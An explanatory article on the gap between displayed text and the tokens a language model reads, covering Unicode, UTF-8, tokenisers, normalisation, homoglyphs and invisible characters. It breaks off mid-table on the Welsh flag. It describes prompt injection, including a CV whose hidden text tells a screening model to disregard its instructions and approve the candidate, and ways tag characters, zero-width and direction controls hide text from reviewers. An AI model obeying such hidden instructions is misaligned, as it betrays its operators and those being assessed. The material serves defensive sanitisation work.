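# Why user input is hard to sanitise for language models: the gap between what people see and what the model reads

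## How one piece of text reaches a screen and a model

Input sanitisation means removing or rewriting parts of what a user submits before a program acts on it. A website's comment form strips out code, and a search box neutralises characters that have a special meaning in the database behind it. The people who run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would like to clean text from strangers in the same way, but two things make this difficult. Language models do not firmly separate instructions from information, and the text a person checks on a screen can differ from the text the model receives.

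This second difficulty arises because a computer's memory holds text as numbers. One chain of software turns those numbers into shapes on a screen, and another turns them into a different set of numbers for the model. The two chains follow separate rules, so one may keep what the other drops. The string "Hi" is short enough to trace through both.

### From code points to the screen

Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. It is usually written as U+ followed by the number in hexadecimal (base 16, with the digits 0 to 9 and A to F). Capital H is U+0048 and small i is U+0069. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, most of them still unassigned, according to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard. When it announced the test version of Unicode 18.0 in May 2026, the Unicode Consortium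 (2026) put the number of characters at 172,848, of which 13,047 were new. The Consortium adds characters but never removes them, so a list of safe and unsafe characters would be long and would have to keep growing.

When someone presses the key for H, the operating system records U+0048. The application stores that number and passes it to the display software, which uses it as an index to find a picture of an H and draws it. (*The Unicode® Standard*, the Unicode Consortium's introduction, describes the same steps for the letter T.) The picture is called a glyph, and a font is a collection of glyphs. Unicode fixes the number and meaning of each character but leaves its shape to the font. Display software only has to make the text legible, so two programs can draw the same string differently and both be correct.

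Characters and glyphs do not always correspond one to one. Many fonts draw "fi" as a single joined shape. The letter ü can be one code point, U+00FC, or two, a plain u followed by a mark that places two dots above it. Normalisation rewrites such equivalents into one agreed form. Hadley (2023), of Adobe Fonts, pointed out at a Unicode workshop that some characters have no visible glyph by design. One is the zero-width space, U+200B, which marks where a word ends in scripts that put no spaces between words, so that layout software can break a line there. If it stands between H and i, memory holds three code points and the screen shows "Hi".

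### From code points to bytes

To store text or send it to another machine, software has to turn code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme is UTF-8, whose internet specification is *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003). Code points up to U+007F take one byte each. This range is ASCII, the old American character set of unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation. Each ASCII byte equals its code point, so "Hi" becomes 48 69 in hexadecimal. Code points from there up to U+07FF take two bytes, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four.

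The zero-width space falls in the three-byte range. Written in binary, 200B is 0010000000001011. UTF-8 cuts these sixteen digits into groups of four, six and six, and puts a fixed prefix in front of each group:

- 1110 and 0010 make 11100010, which is E2;
- 10 and 000000 make 10000000, which is 80;
- 10 and 001011 make 10001011, which is 8B.

In UTF-8, "Hi" with a zero-width space in the middle becomes 48 E2 80 8B 69, which is five bytes instead of the two in plain "Hi". Each character has exactly one valid encoding, and converting the bytes back to text loses nothing. The two strings look the same on screen, but a program that compares them byte by byte can tell them apart.

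### From bytes to tokens

Most language models read text in pieces called tokens, rather than byte by byte. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a vector, a row of values learned in training, and everything it computes about the text starts from these vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenisers whose vocabularies range from 259 entries to more than 256,000. One tokeniser may have a single token for "dogs" while another splits the word into "dog" and "s".

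Byte-pair encoding is the most widely used way to build a vocabulary. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. The vocabulary starts as the 256 possible bytes. A program counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a large body of training text, joins the most common pair into a new token, and replaces every occurrence of the pair with that token. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers want.

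Suppose the training text is "Hi Hi His His Hat". Tokenisers usually split text at the spaces before they count, so no pair spans two words. H is followed by i four times, i by s twice, H by a once, and a by t once. H and i are the most common pair, so the first merge creates the token "Hi". In the second count, the most common pair is "Hi" and s, which occurs twice, so the second merge creates "His". If the loop stops there, the vocabulary has 258 entries. Real vocabularies need many more merges. The tokeniser of *Pearl-Chat* (2026), a small model for the Ugandan language Luganda, started with the 256 bytes and three special tokens and grew to 8,192 entries, which takes 7,933 merges.

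To encode new text, the tokeniser breaks it into bytes and applies the merges in the order training produced them. The toy tokeniser turns "Hi" into one token and "Hit" into two, "Hi" and t. With a zero-width space between its letters, "Hi" becomes the bytes 48 E2 80 8B 69. H and i are no longer neighbours, so neither merge applies and the tokeniser produces five tokens: H, E2, 80, 8B and i.

A tokeniser trained on more text might encode the zero-width space as a single token. Its first two bytes, E2 80, also begin the UTF-8 forms of curly quotation marks and long dashes, so the pair is common and a candidate for early merging. One further merge would then produce the whole character. Altıntaş and colleagues found that some real tokenisers keep a zero-width character as three bytes, some have a token for it, and some delete it, so what the model receives depends on the tokeniser as well as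 the string.

A tokeniser that builds everything from bytes can represent any character, which is a large advantage over older designs. For example, the tokeniser of T5, a Google model from 2020, cannot represent a curly brace, and Altıntaş and colleagues give this as the reason T5 models are poorly suited to many programming languages. But a byte-based tokeniser also passes on invisible characters, unless an earlier step removes them.

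In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) put this to a benign use. They hid marks made from a selected set of 121 invisible characters in documents, so that authors could find out whether a company had trained a model on their work. One check compared the number of tokens for the letter A with and without an invisible character beside it. Ten tokenisers, including those of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, registered the marks. Six standard pipelines for cleaning training data left the marks intact, and the chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out. None of these systems was checking for such marks, so the result describes the ordinary handling that most input gets, not a defence that failed.

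### Four ways for the two versions to part

For a stored string s, let D(s) be what a person sees when software displays s, and let T(s) be the sequence of tokens the tokeniser makes from s. D also depends on the font and the display program, and T on the choice of tokeniser, but the notation leaves these out. Looking at the screen would be enough to check an input if D(s) always determined T(s) and a person could always read D(s). This check can fail in four ways, all of which can be shown with "Hi" and the toy tokeniser.

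| Case | Stored code points | UTF-8 bytes | On screen | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | U+0048 U+0069 | 48 69 | Hi | Hi |
| Look-alike | U+0048 U+0456 | 48 D1 96 | Hi | H, D1, 96 |
| Undisplayed part | U+0048 U+200B U+0069 | 48 E2 80 8B 69 | Hi | H, E2, 80, 8B, i |
| Alternative tokens | U+0048 U+0069 | 48 69 | Hi | H, i |
| Encoded text | U+0053 U+0047 U+006B U+003D | 53 47 6B 3D | SGk= | S, G, k, = |

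**Look-alikes.** Two different strings s₁ and s₂ can look the same on screen, D(s₁) = D(s₂), but reach the model as different input, T(s₁) ≠ T(s₂). In the table, U+0456, a Cyrillic letter used in Ukrainian, has replaced the Latin i. Unicode deliberately includes many such pairs. Most fonts draw the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek o identically, but the Unicode Consortium keeps them as three characters because they belong to three scripts and because older character sets already distinguished them.

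**Undisplayed parts.** A string s can contain a part u that doesn't appear on the screen. If s′ is the same string with u removed, then D(s) = D(s′) but T(s) ≠ T(s′). Strictly, s and s′ are also look-alikes, but this case is treated separately because the reader sees nothing of u, which can be any length, while a look-alike shows the reader something to misread in each position. A lone zero-width space carries no message, but tag characters, an invisible block that includes a copy of the printable ASCII characters, can spell out whole sentences. Page layout can also hide ordinary letters, for instance by showing them in white on a white background.

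**Alternative tokens.** *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines byte-pair encoding as a fixed series of rewriting steps, so T(s) has a single value for a given tokeniser. But the vocabulary allows other token sequences that spell the same string. Foroutan and colleagues work through the string "babab" with two merges, first b with a, then "ba" with b. The tokeniser always produces "ba", "bab", but the four tokens b, a, "ba" and "bab" can spell the string in seven ways. Anyone who can pass tokens directly to a model can use the other six.

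Some models handle these unfamiliar spellings much better than others. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the questions split into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points from 71.7%. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, fell by 29.1 points from 59.5%, which left it not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

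Encoded text is fully visible on screen, but a person has to decode it to get the message. For example, "SGk=" is "Hi" in Base64, a common scheme for writing arbitrary bytes using mostly letters and digits. A model trained on enough Base64 may be able to read it without being told to. The model receives the same four characters that the screen shows, and all of them are ordinary, so a filter that looks for suspicious characters finds none.

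### Commands and data in one sequence

A mismatch between what the screen shows and what the model reads is a security problem because text can change what a model does. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that gets the model to follow instructions its user or operator did not give. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 analysis by David C, one of its technical directors. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so.

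A model may follow a sentence in plain black type as readily as a hidden one. Hiding the sentence removes the human check, because a recruiter who saw it would probably bin the CV. A sanitiser that made the displayed text match what the model reads would help by letting the recruiter see the sentence, but the model could still obey it.

Programmers tend to compare the problem with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is almost thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. For example, a web form might ask for a surname and paste the answer into the command "find the customer whose name is '…'". The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If a customer enters O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and tries to process "Brien" as part of the command, which causes an error. An attacker could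 instead enter a quotation mark followed by valid SQL, and so read or alter the whole database.

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database works out what the command means before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the name can become a command, whatever characters it contains. Sanitising the name by neutralising its quotation marks was a cruder defence, and it could work at all because SQL has a fixed grammar in which only a known set of characters can turn data into commands.

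A language model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's text as a single sequence of tokens, with no such blank to fill. Its only operation is to estimate the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens so far, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The formula has no term for who wrote each token. Chat systems do insert reserved control tokens to mark where a user's turn begins, but these are part of the same sequence, and the model follows them because it was trained to, not because any code enforces them.

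Developers have tried to teach models to distinguish instructions from data by training them to prioritise instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, and by marking off the data with labels. Microsoft found that marking makes a successful injection harder. David C accepts that such methods help but regards them as a layer on top of a technology that does not make this distinction. He thinks there is a good chance that no one will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His description of the mechanism is hard to dispute, but his forecast is a judgement about research that is still under way. The argument against lists of forbidden phrases is firmer, because there are endless ways to reword an instruction and a list can hold only some of them.

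The resulting advice is to limit what a deceived model can do. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone with fewer powers can trick into using its own. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends restricting their actions with ordinary, rule-based software. One simple rule, from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes text from that party. A model reading a stranger's email could then use only the tools its owner would let the stranger use.

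## Look-alike text and what Unicode normalisation merges

A filter that searches messages for a particular word has to find it however the sender typed it. Unicode can encode the é in "café" either as a single code point (U+00E9, stored as the bytes C3 A9) or as a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301, stored as 65 CC 81). A byte-by-byte search for one misses the other, and a byte-level tokeniser starts from different bytes in each case. Normalisation removes this difference, but it merges less than people tend to expect, and its stronger versions change the meaning of some text.

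### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025), better known as Unicode Standard Annex 15, defines when two strings count as the same. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. The two spellings of é are equivalent in this sense, and so are a q followed by a dot above and a dot below and a q followed by the same dots in reverse order. Some pairs of single characters are too, such as the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega. Unicode gives the ohm sign its own code point only because older character sets did.

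Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that have the same underlying identity but may look or behave differently. The ligature ﬁ is compatibility-equivalent to the letters f and i. The full-width Ａ, which East Asian typesetting uses to fill a square cell, is equivalent to an ordinary A. Other examples are ² and 2, a circled 1 and a plain 1, and the no-break space and the ordinary space. Some of these differences are only a matter of style, such as a full-width A in a Japanese address, but changing ² to 2 in a formula alters its meaning.

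### The four forms

Unicode has four normalisation forms, which differ in the kind of equivalence they apply and in whether they leave accented letters split into parts or recombine them. NFD and NFC use only canonical equivalence, while NFKD and NFKC also use compatibility equivalence. The D stands for decomposition and the final C for composition. Compatibility is abbreviated to K because C already stood for composition.

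The procedure has up to three steps:

1. Split each character into its parts, using a table in the Unicode data files, until nothing splits further. The K forms also use the table's compatibility entries.
2. Put any run of combining marks into a fixed order.
3. For NFC and NFKC, recombine letters and marks wherever a suitable single character exists.

For example, a D with dots above and below can be stored as Ḋ, a single code point that includes the dot above, followed by a combining dot below. Step 1 splits this into D, dot above, dot below. Step 2 moves the dot below ahead of the dot above, which gives the NFD form. NFC then joins the D and the dot below into Ḍ and leaves the dot above as a separate mark, because Unicode has no single character with both dots. The letter looks the same as before, but both of its code points have changed.

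Here is what each form does to six short pieces of text:

| Text | Stored as | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| é, one code point | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| é, two code points | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 |
| Ligature ﬁ | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 (fi) | U+0066 U+0069 (fi) |
| Full-width Ａ | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+FF21 | U+0041 (A) | U+0041 (A) |
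| Superscript ² | U+00B2 | U+00B2 | U+00B2 | U+0032 (2) | U+0032 (2) |
| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 |

The two spellings of é have the same result in every column. Annex 15 guarantees that if x and y are canonically equivalent, then NFC(x) = NFC(y) and NFD(x) = NFD(y). It guarantees the same of the K forms for compatibility equivalents. A program can test whether two strings are equivalent by normalising both and comparing the bytes. Normalising again to the same form changes nothing. No form alters text made only of ASCII characters, so all four leave most English prompts unchanged.

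The guarantee does not extend to strings that a program joins. Suppose an application's own text ends in the letter a, and a user's message begins with a combining circumflex. Each piece is in NFC, but the joined text is not, because NFC combines those two characters into the single character â. An application that normalises the user's message and then pastes it into a longer prompt can therefore pass an unnormalised string to the model. Normalising again around the join is enough to fix this.

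Software also needs up-to-date tables. The Consortium promises that a string's normal form will never change between versions of Unicode, provided both versions contain all its characters. A program with older tables may fail to normalise newer characters.

### What survives every form

The Cyrillic а in the last row of the table looks the same as a Latin a in most fonts, but none of the four normalisation forms changes it. Normalisation only merges characters that Unicode regards as the same character. The ohm sign becomes an omega because the two are one letter with two code points, but the Latin o and the Cyrillic о stay separate because they are letters of different alphabets. All four forms can leave a whole look-alike word unchanged, such as "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope" but is made of five Cyrillic letters.

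Adding the missing mappings to the normalisation tables would protect English readers from disguised words, but it would also corrupt ordinary Russian. For example, replacing each letter of the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, with its Latin look-alike would turn it into the English "cop".

Normalisation also leaves most invisible characters in place. The zero-width space has no parts to split into and no equivalent to replace it, so "Hi" with a zero-width space in the middle keeps all three code points in every normalisation form. A related Unicode operation, NFKC_Casefold, applies the NFKC mappings, converts capitals to lower case, and deletes every code point that Unicode marks as "default ignorable", which includes most invisible characters. It turns the three-code-point "Hi" into "hi". Losing the capitals is harmless when a website compares two usernames, but it makes the operation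 a poor choice for cleaning text that a model will read.

### What the K forms destroy

NFKC removes more disguises than NFC, but a sanitiser that uses it can also change the meaning of legitimate text. NFKC turns x² into x2, which is a different expression. It also replaces ¼ with the digits 1 and 4 on either side of a slash, so 1¼ cups of flour in a recipe becomes 11⁄4 cups. Mathematicians use letters in special typefaces for particular objects, and both NFKC and NFKD reduce these to plain letters.

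NFKC also causes problems in natural languages. Altıntaş and Raffel (2026), in *MoTo*, a proposal to give each language its own tokeniser within a single model, point out that it removes spelling distinctions that carry meaning in Arabic, Farsi and Japanese. They consider NFC safer. It can reorder Arabic marks, such as the signs for a doubled consonant and a short vowel, but this doesn't change the word's meaning.

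Annex 15 warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Unicode Consortium compares them to converting text to capitals, which helps when looking for a match but does damage when the result replaces the original. The K forms do less harm where the permitted characters are already restricted, as in usernames or variable names, but a chat system that accepts homework, recipes and Japanese has no such restriction.

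### Comparing strings by their skeletons

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also called Unicode Technical Standard 39, offers a test of whether two strings are easy to confuse, including when they contain look-alikes from different scripts. The test uses a data file that assigns characters a "prototype", a sequence of one or more characters with the same shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic с is the Latin c, and the prototype of the digit 1 is the letter l. Some prototypes are longer. The ligature œ maps to o followed by e, and m maps to r followed by n, because "rn" and "m" are hard to tell apart in many fonts. Any character not in the file is its own prototype. The file lists about 6,565 characters, according to the blogger paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

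To compute what the standard calls the skeleton of a string, a program does the following:

1. It converts the string to NFD.
2. It deletes all default-ignorable code points.
3. It replaces each remaining character with its prototype.
4. It converts the result to NFD again.

If the string contains Hebrew, Arabic or other right-to-left letters, the program first rearranges the characters into the order they appear on screen. Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical.

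Suppose someone tries to register the name "pаypаl" with a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a. The first two steps change nothing, and the third replaces each Cyrillic а with a Latin a, so the skeleton is "paypal". The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the website can refuse the registration. Adding a zero-width space to the false name would not avoid the match, because step 2 deletes it.

The same procedure would ruin a message if a sanitiser passed the skeleton on to the model. The words "modem" and "modern" both have the skeleton "rnodern". This match is correct for comparison, because the two words are easy to confuse at a glance, but replacing either with its skeleton produces a word that does not exist. Similarly, the measurement "11 mm" becomes "ll rnrn". If m were the shared prototype instead, every "modern" would become "modem". The Consortium therefore says that skeletons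 are not for display and likens them to hash codes, short values that programs compute from data to compare it quickly. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a website that stores them has to recompute them after an upgrade.

Paultendo counted 31 characters for which prototypes and NFKC give different results. One is ſ, the long s of old printed books. NFKC turns it into s, the letter it stands for, while the data file gives its prototype as f, the letter it resembles. "ſin" therefore becomes "sin" under NFKC and "fin" under the prototype mapping, and a program that uses both can get different answers depending on which it applies first.

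A skeleton is also useful only if there is something to compare it with. A website can compare a new name with those already registered, but there is no list of the words a stranger's paragraph should contain. A filter could instead look for words that mix scripts. This catches "pаypаl", which mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters, but misses "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. The filter could also flag any word that has a look-alike in another script, but the Unicode Consortium expects that test to flag many legitimate words because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters share a shape. For example, it would flag the English word "circle" in a geometry question, because Cyrillic letters can form a word that looks the same.

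### What tokenisers do by default

Whether any of this merging happens before a model reads its input depends partly on the tokeniser, since some tokenisers normalise text as their first step. Altıntaş and colleagues list the setting for each of the fourteen they compare:

| Normalisation | Tokenisers | Merges the two spellings of é? | Turns Ａ into A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Phi-3, Tekken (from Mistral), BLOOM, Comma, mBERT, ByT5 | No | No |
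| NFC | Qwen-3, Aya | Yes, as one code point | No |
| NFD | TokenMonster | Yes, as two code points | No |
| NFKC | XGLM | Yes, as one code point | Yes |

Ten of the fourteen apply no normalisation form. Their vocabularies can contain two tokens that both display as é, and the model has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. The advantage is that the model receives exactly what the user sent. XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, is the only one to use NFKC, which turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2. XGLM can therefore neither receive a superscript 2 nor write one, which would be a drawback in a model that people ask about physics.

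### TokSuite: the same model with fourteen tokenisers

Comparing XGLM with GPT-4o would reveal little about the effect of normalisation, because the two models differ in nearly everything else. Altıntaş and colleagues built TokSuite to avoid this problem. They trained fourteen models with different tokenisers but the same architecture, text collection and number of training tokens. Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its token vectors. The models also had the same starting values, including the vectors for tokens that appear in more than one vocabulary. The training text was 40% English, with the rest divided equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

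The benchmark starts with easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France or the number of days in a week, chosen because most of the models could answer them. Native speakers then wrote altered versions that keep the meaning but change the characters. The score is the relative drop in accuracy, (A − A′)/A, where A is the accuracy on the original questions and A′ the accuracy on the altered ones. Average accuracy on the original English questions was 95%, so a fall to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers would be a drop of about 0.74.

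Unicode styling, such as full-width or circled letters, did more harm than any other category in the benchmark, including typing errors and mathematical markup. The average drop was 0.53. Thirteen models had drops between 0.51 and 0.61, while XGLM's was 0.11. The detailed results for English show where its advantage lies:

| Change to the text | Does NFKC undo it? | Drop for XGLM | Drops for the other thirteen |
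|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | Yes | 0.07 | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| Superscript or subscript letters | Yes | 0.08 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Letters in circles or brackets | Mostly | 0.19 | 0.57 to 0.81 |
| Accents added to letters | No | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Upside-down letters | No | 0.87 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| Homoglyphs from other scripts | No | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.28 |

XGLM did far better than the rest only where NFKC restores the plain letters. It did worst of all on upside-down text, which people imitate using unrelated characters with the right shape. Its drop of 0.19 on enclosed letters may come from the bracketed ones, because NFKC turns a single bracketed p into three characters and leaves the brackets in the text. The two NFC tokenisers, Qwen-3 and Aya, did no better on styled text than those with no normalisation, as expected, because NFC ignores compatibility equivalence.

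Homoglyphs did surprisingly little harm, with an average drop of 0.11. XGLM shared the best result with Phi-3, which does not normalise, so NFKC cannot explain that result. The questions were easy, and a model may still recognise one from its intact words. The homoglyph result is therefore weak evidence about longer or harder text, or about whether a filter that searches for exact words would detect the substitution.

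The researchers also inserted zero-width characters into the Chinese and Farsi questions. Accuracy barely changed in Chinese, rising by 0.01 on average, but fell by 0.24 in Farsi. Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the difference to Farsi spelling, which uses some of these characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one disturbs signals the model has learned to use.

TokSuite's comparison does not isolate the effect of NFKC, because XGLM's tokeniser also has an unusually large vocabulary, builds it with a different algorithm and collapses repeated spaces. But none of these other differences would explain why its advantage appears on full-width letters and not on upside-down ones. Increasing model size did not help much either. Three models with the Llama-3.2 tokeniser, at 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters, had drops of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60 on Unicode styling.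 When Altıntaş and colleagues ran the benchmark on industry-scale models with much longer training, they found only modest improvements in robustness overall. Results from models of this size cannot show whether today's largest chat models still have trouble with circled letters.

### A small gain from NFC

A cleaner test changes only the tokeniser's normalisation setting. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran one in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, a study of 54 tokenisers. They trained a 1.27-billion-parameter model for each tokeniser, using the same architecture and number of training tokens. Three pairs of tokenisers differed only in whether they applied NFC.

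The measure was bits per byte, which records how well a model predicts text. For a text of B bytes that the tokeniser cuts into n tokens,

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n.

Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0, and the score rises as those probabilities fall. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable between tokenisers that split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Meister and colleagues advise counting the bytes of the original text because normalisation can change the count, for example by reducing é from three bytes to two.

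NFC lowered the average over 31 languages in all three pairs, by 0.0019, 0.0036 and 0.0038 bits per byte. Only the two larger reductions were too big to be explained by the small changes in score that come from retraining a model with different random starting values. On held-out text from the training mixture, none of the three differences was distinguishable from noise, probably because about two-thirds of that mixture was English, mathematics and computer code. Most such text is ASCII, which NFC doesn't change, whereas the 31-language average gives Greek and Vietnamese the same weight as English.

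These effects are small. Training a tokeniser on English alone, the most damaging change in the study, raised the same average by 0.0386, about ten times as much as the best NFC result lowered it. But the direction agrees with Altıntaş and Raffel, who found NFC the best setting in early trials across 21 languages. NFC did better than leaving text unnormalised even for Arabic and Farsi, where the reordering of marks had raised some concern. For a developer who wants the two spellings of é to reach the model as one, the evidence suggests that NFC does not harm prediction quality and may improve it slightly.

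## Characters that leave nothing on the screen

Unlike look-alike letters, several hundred Unicode characters are normally invisible, and the normalisation forms leave most of them in the text. The main families are zero-width characters, variation selectors, direction controls and tag characters. Ordinary writing needs all four, so an invisible character does not by itself indicate an attack.

### Why software draws nothing

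When a font has no picture for an ordinary letter, the program should draw a box or some other stand-in. If it drew nothing for ka, a letter used in Hindi and the Unicode Consortium's example, readers would think the text did not contain the letter. The zero-width joiner, which makes its neighbours connect, has no shape of its own even in a program that fully supports it, so a program that does not support it should draw nothing.

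Unicode marks the characters that programs should hide in this way as "default ignorable", the property that the skeleton procedure uses to decide what to delete. It covers all variation selectors, almost all format characters (which affect the text around them instead of standing for a letter or symbol), and a few others, such as the fillers that hold an empty place in a Korean syllable. It also covers ranges set aside for future characters of this kind. The largest, U+E0000 to U+E0FFF, has 4,096 code points, of which tag characters and variation selectors take up 337. Programs should hide the unassigned code points too, so that old software handles new format characters correctly. A filter that lists only assigned characters would therefore miss thousands of code points that draw nothing.

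Some characters with no visible shape lack the property. Spaces lack it because they take up room on the line and a reader can select them. Control characters, the 65 codes that Unicode inherited from older standards for things like tabs and backspaces, also lack it. In a note on the definition, *Default Ignorables*, Davis (2008) argued that a stray control character indicates a problem with the text, so a program should show a missing-character sign instead of hiding the character. The standard now recommends this for any control character that a program cannot interpret.

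These rules only cover how text is displayed. A program that hides a default ignorable character still keeps it in the stored text, and the character is usually included when someone copies or sends that text. Programs may offer a "Show Hidden" mode that displays a visible symbol for such characters, but the standard does not require one.

### Zero-width characters

Thai and Khmer need the zero-width space to allow line breaks between words. The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a line break. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, another chapter of the standard, suggests placing one after the "e" in "base+delta" to keep the plus sign on the same line as "base".

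Two other characters control how letters connect. Most letters in an Arabic-script word join up, as in handwriting. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps two letters apart without leaving a gap, and Persian spelling depends on it. In *mi-ravam*, "I go", the prefix and the verb stay unconnected but form one word. This character's name in the Iranian national character set is "pseudo space". The zero-width joiner, U+200D, makes letters connect, and can also give a letter that stands alone its connected form.

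In Indian scripts, the same two characters affect how a consonant is written when it has lost its built-in vowel. A joiner placed after the sign that removes the vowel produces a shortened "half-form" of the consonant, while a non-joiner there usually leaves the sign visible. The Unicode Consortium says search programs should normally skip both characters, but warns that doing so blindly in Indian scripts can erase distinctions that matter to readers.

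Emoji also use the joiner. A woman emoji, a joiner and a laptop emoji appear as a single picture of a woman at a computer. Without the joiner, the woman and the laptop appear as separate pictures.

Some zero-width characters get into text by accident. U+FEFF, the byte order mark, can stand at the start of a file to show the order of its bytes. If a program joins two files without removing the second file's mark, the mark ends up in the middle of the text, where it invisibly prevents a line break.

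The combining grapheme joiner, U+034F, is an invisible character that prevents all four normalisation forms from reordering the combining marks on either side of it. Hebrew texts need it where the order of vowel points carries information. It also means that two strings can look the same, differ only in the order of their marks and the presence of the joiner, and remain different after normalisation.

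### Variation selectors

A variation selector follows a character and picks one of its shapes. Unicode has 256 in its general series. Sixteen are in the block U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and the Unicode Consortium's *Variation Selectors Supplement* lists the other 240, from U+E0100 to U+E01EF.

Many people send an invisible character every day without knowing it. The pencil ✏ existed as a black-and-white symbol before emoji came to Unicode, so a program may draw it as a plain symbol or a coloured picture. Adding the invisible character U+FE0F after the pencil specifies the picture, and adding U+FE0E specifies the plain symbol.

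Chinese characters need selectors because one character can have several accepted shapes, and a text sometimes has to specify which. For 1,002 of them, a selector also preserves a distinction that normalisation would otherwise remove. Like the ohm sign, each is canonically equivalent to a standard character, so every normalisation form replaces it with that character. Writing the standard character followed by a selector avoids this, because normalisation does not change that pair.

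A selector changes how the preceding character is displayed only if the pair appears on one of three official lists. Otherwise, it should have no visible effect. No list pairs the letter H with a selector, so an H followed by one selector, or by a hundred, looks like a plain H.

### Direction controls and Trojan Source

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English words inside them run from left to right. Software stores the text in reading order and works out the screen positions with a set of rules called the bidirectional algorithm. Letters have a fixed direction, but most punctuation takes its direction from the surrounding text, so an exclamation mark after an English name in a Hebrew sentence can land on the wrong side of the name.

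Unicode has twelve invisible characters for correcting such cases. Three behave like zero-width letters with a fixed direction, and placing one beside the exclamation mark determines where that mark appears. The other nine mark the start or end of a stretch of text that the software should lay out separately. The strongest, called overrides, force every character in the stretch to run in the same direction.

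A right-to-left override can make a reader see a different word from the one stored, because it changes the order in which letters are displayed. If the override precedes the stored letters s, t, o, p, the screen shows "pots", but the model still receives "stop", along with the override.

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson applied this to computer programs in 2021, in an attack they named Trojan Source. A compiler, which turns source code into software that runs, processes the code in stored order and skips programmers' comments. Many languages allowed direction controls inside comments, and controls in the right places could make part of a comment look like working code. A reviewer might approve a file because the screen shows a password check that the compiler skips as a comment. The Unicode Consortium now has a guide for programming language designers, *Unicode Source Code Handling*, which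 deals with security problems in program text.

Code that a language model reads has the same weakness. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) evaluated how well GPT models understand source code altered with right-to-left overrides, zero-width non-joiners, homoglyphs and backspaces. In some programs, a backspace stored in a file hides the character before it on screen without deleting it from the file.

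### Tag characters and the flag of Wales

Tag characters were originally meant to label the language of plain text. A web page can mark a passage as French in its code, but a plain text file has nowhere to put such a label. Unicode therefore added invisible copies of the printable ASCII characters for spelling out a language code, and another character, U+E0001, to mark where the code begins. Because the copies were separate from ordinary letters, software could easily recognise and skip them. The standard still describes them as able to express "only tag values and never textual content itself".

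Language tagging with these characters proved complicated and unnecessary, and Unicode deprecated them in version 5.1 (2008), keeping them in the standard but advising against their use. It lifted the deprecation for most of the block in version 8.0 (2015) and for the end tag, U+E007F, in version 9.0 (2016), for use in emoji. The language tag character remains deprecated.

The new use was flags of regions within countries. Most national flags are a pair of special letters, such as F and R for France, but Wales has no two-letter country code. Its code is gbwls, for Great Britain and Wales, and its flag consists of seven code points:

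| Code point | Character | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| U+1F3F4 | Black flag | F0 9F 8F B4 |
| U+E0067 | Tag g | F3 A0 81 A7 |
| U+E0062 | Tag b | F3 A0 81 A2 |
| U+E0077 | Tag w | F3 A0 81 B7 |
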